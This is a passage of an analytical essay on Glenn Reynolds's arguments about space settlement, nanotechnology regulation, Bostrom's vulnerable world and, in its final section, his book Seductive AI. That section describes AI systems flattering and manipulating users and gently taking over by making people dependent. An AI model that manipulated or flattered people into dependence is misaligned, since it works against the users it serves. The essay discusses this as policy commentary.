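### Jerry Pournelle and the Starship essay

Much of this optimism came from Jerry Pournelle, a science-fiction writer whose columns in Galaxy magazine Reynolds read as a boy. In a tribute excerpted on the weblog Isegoria, Reynolds recalled the 1970s as a decade when people predicted famine, exhausted resources and nuclear war. He wrote that Pournelle "actually did the math" and concluded that people could "survive with style". Satellites would supply power and asteroids materials, while an open frontier would keep politics on Earth from becoming a fight over fixed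 shares. This argument is about scarcity, which a frontier that supplied Earth would relieve even if its settlers could never survive on their own.

Pournelle is also the hero of Instapundit's *And Away We Go!*, an essay Reynolds published in May 2026 after SpaceX first flew version 3 of Starship, its giant reusable rocket. Reynolds called Starship "a full-fledged interplanetary spaceship". It burns methane, which Zubrin had shown settlers could make from the Martian atmosphere. Reynolds expected it to make a Moon base, orbiting solar power stations and large structures in orbit practical. Putting data centres in orbit would provide the steady flow of launches needed to make each launch cheap, as Starlink had done for the Falcon rockets. Rough modelling by students in his space law seminar had found that AI-controlled robots could build such structures "much, much faster" than people could.

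Reynolds also gave a political reason. Pournelle had thought that people would almost certainly settle space, but that it mattered who got there first. Reynolds wanted it to be Americans rather than, for example, the Chinese, because he regards the United States as the planet's "beacon of freedom and hope". He had made a similar case in 2002, with the United Nations as the rival. The essay contains nothing about extinction or keeping a colony alive without Earth.

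He admitted that the rocket still had bugs, but he claimed more than the evidence supported. According to Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026), one of the booster's 33 engines shut down early during the climb, and others malfunctioned during its attempted return. The flight was also suborbital, as were all of the first thirteen Starship tests.

### SpaceX's own survival argument

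SpaceX uses the survival argument in its prospectus. Under the heading "Why This Matters Now", the company warns that living on one planet exposes humanity to existential threats, and proposes "species-level redundancy" as the answer. It adds, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." That example is a natural disaster, whereas Reynolds worried mainly about weapons.

SpaceX puts its potential market at $28.5 trillion, of which $26.5 trillion is in AI and only $370 billion in space. It tells investors that carrying people and cargo to the Moon and Mars involves "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist", and that it may be unable to say when its plans for industry on other worlds will happen. A company selling shares has reason to make its purpose sound grand and a legal duty to disclose the risks, so these warnings are better evidence of how far along the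 plans are than its statements of purpose.

Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, has a financial stake in settlement. He could receive up to a billion shares for meeting a set of goals, and Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026) reports that one of them is a Martian settlement of at least a million people. A colony could meet that population target while still depending on Earth.

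### Where the plans stand in late 2026

Starship has advanced quickly since Reynolds wrote his essay. It first reached orbit on 28 September, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026). Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports that on the next flight, in November, Starship released 26 satellites, spent most of a day in orbit and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it with mechanical arms. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

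Refuelling is the next big obstacle. Starship cannot carry enough propellant to reach orbit and then go on to the Moon, so tankers must first fill a depot in orbit. Nobody has transferred fuel in space on that scale, as Greenwood (2026) explains in *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*. Musk expects a Moon landing to need six or eight tanker flights, while a member of NASA's safety panel has suggested it could take as many as 22 launches. The plan is also complicated because the refuelling will take place in two separate orbits if NASA uses Starship as the Artemis IV lander, according to Dinner (2026) in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*. NASA is aiming for a landing by 2028.

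Mars is further off, and Musk keeps changing his dates for it. Shimabukuro's AI-assisted digest of GeekWire reporting traces the changes. In 2024 Musk expected a Martian city within 20 years, or 30 at most. By February 2026 he wanted to build a city on the Moon first and start on the Martian one in five to seven years. He has talked of sending people to Mars with more than a million tons of equipment and supplies. The table multiplies a million metric tons by three launch prices from the prospectus, the last of which is SpaceX's target of at least 99 per cent below the historical average.

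| Launch price | Per kilogram | A million tons to Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | $18,500 | $18.5 trillion |
| First Falcon 9, 2010 | about $2,700 | about $2.7 trillion |
| SpaceX's aim for Starship | $185 or less | $185 billion or less |

These figures cover only the trip to Earth orbit and leave out the tankers. Version 3 should carry 100 tons, so a million tons would fill 10,000 ships. If each ship needed six tankers, the lower of Musk's figures for the Moon, the total would be 70,000 launches. SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches by March 2026. The table still supports Reynolds's emphasis on cost, because at the old prices launching the cargo alone would have made a city on Mars unaffordable.

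But cheap launch does not make a colony self-sufficient. Chris McKay, a NASA scientist who has studied the habitability of other worlds for more than forty years, told GeekWire that he saw no prospect of permanent settlements. For at least a century, he expects something like an Antarctic research station, with crews rotating home. Nobody has built the fully closed life support that Reynolds asked for in his column, and he did not mention it in the 2026 essay. Low launch prices may even delay that work, since a colony that can import spare parts and food cheaply has less reason to make its own.

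## Dispersal compared with prohibition

Self-sufficient colonies are decades away at best, so people will have to manage dangerous technologies on Earth first. One way is prohibition, a legal ban on developing or possessing a technology. Reynolds argued against banning molecular nanotechnology at about the time he argued for settling space. He did not combine the two arguments, although they are easy to read as a general preference for spreading people and tools over forbidding things. In the column hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he accepted prevention as a short-term measure and did not discuss bans. In his long article on nanotechnology, he never mentioned leaving Earth.

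### Bill Joy and relinquishment

Reynolds was partly answering Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) asked humanity to give up some lines of research, which he called relinquishment. He worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves. He also feared that knowledge alone, which anyone can copy, would soon be enough for mass destruction, whereas a nuclear bomb also needs uranium or plutonium that someone has to mine and refine. Companies were pursuing these technologies for profit, so governments could not confine the work to a few national laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb.

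Joy had already considered and rejected Reynolds's remedy. He wrote that some serious people were suggesting that humanity move beyond Earth as quickly as possible. He asked who would take responsibility for the majority left behind, and suspected that settlers would take their problems with them. He also distrusted technical defences. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of machines that would find and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy thought nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere itself.

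Joy's model for relinquishment was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The weapons would have taken an enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then have copied them easily. He admitted that policing a similar agreement on the new technologies would require inspections on an "unprecedented scale", in laboratories and online, that would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to expose colleagues who broke it.

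The example is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments did not understand its size until defectors described it around 1990.

### Three options for nanotechnology

In *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003), Reynolds compared an outright ban on nanotechnology, its confinement to classified military work, and modest regulation of open civilian research. He chose the third. The article, published in a Harvard law journal, revised *Forward to the Future*, his 2002 paper for the Pacific Research Institute. The institute was not neutral, as its technology director wanted a paper to counter groups that called nanotechnology the end of the world, according to UPI's *Nano research should study consequences* (2002).

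Reynolds granted that fears of nanotechnology had some rational basis, since a device that could destroy cancer cells could also destroy nerve cells. But he expected problems with a ban. Lawmakers would first have to define nanotechnology. If they banned only assemblers, the machines that would put atoms in place, researchers could do almost all the work legally and finish in secret. A broader definition would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because the main tools were computers and microscopes that laboratories often built themselves. And officials would have to approve any research close to the line, which would slow honest scientists without stopping dishonest ones.

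The fourth and biggest problem was that a ban, Reynolds wrote, "must be both universal and perfect to be any good." If it stopped 99.999 per cent of research but missed a few projects run by rogue states, those states would have a monopoly on a powerful technology and everyone else would lack the means to build countermeasures.

Reynolds thought military secrecy was a smaller mistake than prohibition, because someone outside the rogue states would still understand the technology. But the Atomic Energy Act was a discouraging precedent. It made some information secret from the moment anyone discovered it. One small company with no government contracts applied for a patent and learned that it would lose access to its own invention until its staff had security clearances. Nanotechnology would be harder to keep secret because more people already had the relevant knowledge. Reynolds also expected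 secret devices to be less reliable, since fewer people would check them, and he worried that Pentagon officials might decide who received a cure for cancer or old age.

Reynolds's model for the third option was biotechnology. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that genetic engineering might create infectious forms of cancer. They suspended the riskiest experiments, met at Asilomar in California to write guidelines, and resumed work under National Institutes of Health rules based on those guidelines. Many companies followed the rules voluntarily. The feared epidemics did not occur, and a new industry developed. Reynolds credited much of this to professional culture. People discount self-regulation, he said in Semiconductor Digest's *Nano should regulate itself before the government does, report says* (2002), but "it's the reason we comb our hair and mow the lawn."

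This success story starts with a temporary relinquishment. Reynolds accepted that a pause on particular kinds of nanotechnology might be appropriate one day, but he objected in 2003 to a general pause because it would "more likely keep us in the dark than keep us safe." He and Joy both relied on scientists' ethics, but they disagreed about whether anyone could make a pause last once the knowledge had spread. The Soviet case suggests that Reynolds was right to doubt it.

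Reynolds was less confident about biotechnology's future than its past. Scientists could already synthesise viruses in ordinary laboratories with off-the-shelf equipment, and he thought this danger might be more immediate than any from nanotechnology. He thought the rules would need review as the tools became cheaper, but he also expected the same advances to make such threats easier to counter.

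### The controls Reynolds accepted

Reynolds did not want every kind of nanotechnology to be available to everyone. He considered deliberate abuse a bigger problem than accidents and assessed several ways to limit both.

| Control | How it would work | Reynolds's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Laboratories keep self-copying machines in, and design them to need materials not found in nature | Government can certainly regulate research for safety |
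| Inherent safety | Encrypted instructions, a limit on generations, a record of changes | Probably effective against accidents, and some help against abuse |
| Licensing | Only approved professionals work with the riskiest devices | Incomplete, because serious offenders can steal, bribe or improvise |
| Export controls | Governments keep the technology from hostile states | Modestly effective in some fields, but nanotechnology is easier to hide than a nuclear programme |
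| Professional ethics | Researchers watch one another | Many advantages, but not sufficient alone |

He also praised the Foresight Institute's draft guidelines as a promising start, though he was a director of the institute. Under them, developers would share the capacity to build molecular manufacturing systems only with "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines, while finished products that met the guidelines could circulate freely. His praise for these restrictions is the clearest evidence that he did not want to disperse powerful technology without limit. According to the Foresight Institute's *Finding a rational approach to nanotech opportunities and dangers*, he had already recommended reasonable regulation and governments willing to police abuses in a December 2001 column on nanotechnology, two months after Hawking's interview.

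Reynolds's main worry about regulation was that it would be too strict. He borrowed an argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had found that very demanding rules often go unused. For example, American officials had to regulate workplace poisons so stringently that they had controlled only ten. Reynolds wanted rules to change in small steps as knowledge grew, and he wanted more public money spent on studying nanotechnology's effects on society. UPI reported that Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told a meeting that the national research programme spent 0.5 per cent of its budget on environmental and health effects. The Human Genome Project had set aside 5 per cent for ethical, legal and social questions.

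Reynolds made another exception for weapons, and wanted to keep the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear arms in orbit. When HobbySpace asked in 2006 about loosening the American export rules that burdened small space companies, he answered that "the control of missile technology is a nontrivial matter." But he expected the rules to matter only for "a decade or so", after which the technology would be too widespread to control. More than a decade later, the United States still restricts exports of rocket technology.

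These exceptions, building a large missile and putting a warhead into orbit, require equipment that other governments have a good chance of noticing. Reynolds did not state it as a rule, but he seems to have accepted strict control where cheating was conspicuous and given up on it where a few people could cheat unseen, as they could with the biological weapons he feared most.

### Tools in many hands

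Reynolds put more trust in ordinary people in *An Army of Davids*. In a chapter called "A Pack, Not a Herd", he argued that people with phones and good information can often respond to terrorism and disasters faster than the authorities. In the best-known example, passengers on United Flight 93 learned by phone on September 11, 2001, that hijackers had flown other planes into buildings, and they fought back before any official could help them. He had reasoned similarly about nanotechnology, hoping that researchers with the right values would notice misconduct that government inspectors would miss.

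The passengers on Flight 93 knew what was coming because three other planes had already hit their targets. A crowd learns quickly from a first attack only if enough people survive it, so Flight 93 is a poor guide to the biological weapons Reynolds feared.

The tools he expected people to have were also far more powerful than phones. In 2005, a year before he published his own chapter on the Singularity, he reviewed a book on the subject by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Is The Singularity Here?*, he described a plausible future in which the average person could do things that only nation-states could do at the time, such as travel in space. Nation-states can also build weapons of mass destruction, and a few people with the same abilities would want to build them.

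Whether open research is safer than a ban depends on how well defences keep up with the growing number of attackers. Suppose a ban leaves one hostile project with a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and no defence against it. Suppose open research allows twenty such projects but also produces defences that stop 95 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Each project then has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 per cent, which is almost the same as under the ban. If the defences stop only half of the attacks, the risk under open research rises to about 64 per cent.

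These numbers are invented, but they show a tension between Reynolds's texts. In arguing against a ban on nanotechnology, he assumes that open research will give defenders a good chance. In the settlement column, he suspected that attackers would have the advantage in the long run, at least with biological weapons. The two views are compatible if openness is the best policy for the next few decades and settlement is the insurance for when openness fails. This reading is reasonable, but it is an inference.

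Dispersing people limits the damage from a catastrophe, but spreading technology along with them may make one more likely. Settlement could make open research less dangerous, unless the research led to a catastrophe that affected Earth and the colonies alike. It would also make prohibition harder, because a ban has to be universal and each independent colony would add another government that had to enforce it. Colonists would have a strong reason to refuse, since they would need versatile laboratories and factories to survive without supplies from Earth.

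### A vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the strongest case against relying on openness. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could have made from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom argues that governments could not have banned such common materials, and that a few people would have used the weapon even if it killed them.

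Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve the worst problems of global coordination, and people's motives vary widely. Leaving it might require policing so thorough that nobody could prepare an attack in private. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, and acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system.

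Bostrom and Reynolds largely agree on what an effective ban would require. Reynolds thought that a ban on nanotechnology would need deep surveillance of many fields of research, and took this as a reason to give up on a ban. Bostrom also takes the drawbacks of surveillance seriously, but thinks they may be worth accepting if the alternative is devastation. Space settlement only partly addresses his concern, because he counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, and a colony could save the species without preventing deaths on that scale on Earth.

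Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes an alternative in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, especially those that do not depend on a central authority. His examples for disease include better ventilation, air filters and vaccines. Reynolds similarly hopes that countermeasures will spread along with threats, but Buterin does not assume that they will do so unaided. His approach is promising against germs because clean air protects against many of them at once, including some that nobody has invented yet. It would not protect against Bostrom's homemade nuclear weapon. The choice between Buterin's approach and Bostrom's therefore depends partly on which technologies remain to be invented, which nobody knows.

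### AI and *Seductive AI*

Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so Reynolds's advice on nanotechnology remains untested. According to Hot Air, he conceded in his February 2026 essay on the Singularity that the promises of the early 2000s were "not coming true nearly as quickly as hoped", while AI had advanced further than almost anyone expected. He added that people had arguably already fought "genetically enhanced super pathogens" from Chinese laboratories that had American government funding. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but if he is right, it came from official research rather than from the spread of tools to private citizens.

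AI had been a side issue in Reynolds's 2003 article. Joy feared that intelligent machines would outcompete humans and drive them extinct. Reynolds replied that intelligence might not have much to do with world domination, since the people ruling the world had not gained power by being clever. He thought scientists overrated intellect because they were proudest of it.

In 2026 he drew a much less comforting conclusion from the same premise. He wrote at the end of the February essay that bots "don't have to be brilliant to fool and manipulate humans", because people are easy to fool. *Glenn Reynolds Jumps The Shark At Warp Speed* (2026), a post on a hostile weblog, quotes the line. He told The Blaze that machines improve every year while people's ability to see through them is "a flat line". If he is right, his old reply to Joy fails, because a machine would not need to be smarter than people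 to gain power over them.

He developed the warning in a 48-page book published that May. According to Encounter Books' *Seductive AI* (2026), AI could take over gently by anticipating people's needs until they could no longer do or imagine anything without it. The Washington Examiner's *Review of Seductive AI* (2026) divides his examples into sex robots, digital companions and chatbots that flatter their users. Reynolds thought widely available sex robots would "virtually end humanity as we know it in a couple of generations" because people would stop having children.

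The timescale is too short for extinction. If couples averaged one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, so a quarter as many people would remain after two generations. But a long enough decline could threaten the species, and settlers who took robot partners with them would face the same threat.

Reynolds's legal remedy is a fiduciary duty, the obligation that a lawyer or trustee owes to someone who relies on their superior knowledge. AI companies would have to act in their users' interests and in good faith, disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences. They would be liable for a system's breaches as if a human employee had committed them. This fits his earlier view that space tourists should be free to accept risks, because manipulated users cannot give the informed consent that passengers can.

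The duty would be most useful against a company that profits from making its customers dependent. It is less suited to the damage that worried Reynolds most. A company could faithfully serve a customer who is delighted with a robot partner and still contribute to a falling birth rate. The threat of a lawsuit also would not deter a hostile government or somebody running a manipulative system anonymously. In *Seductive AI*, a review for the University Bookman, Folks writes that Reynolds does not call for eliminating AI or claim to know how to regulate it without losing its benefits.

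His other remedy is cultural. He hopes people will take more pride in what makes them human, and he sees the beginnings of this in vandalism of technology companies' billboards and attacks on delivery robots. The Washington Examiner objects that such destruction is hardly praiseworthy. Reynolds also compares AI to the demons and djinn of folklore, and says the traditional advice was to refuse to deal with them. Such refusal is relinquishment by individuals, and it avoids the objection he raised against Joy because one person's refusal can do some good even when everyone else carries on.
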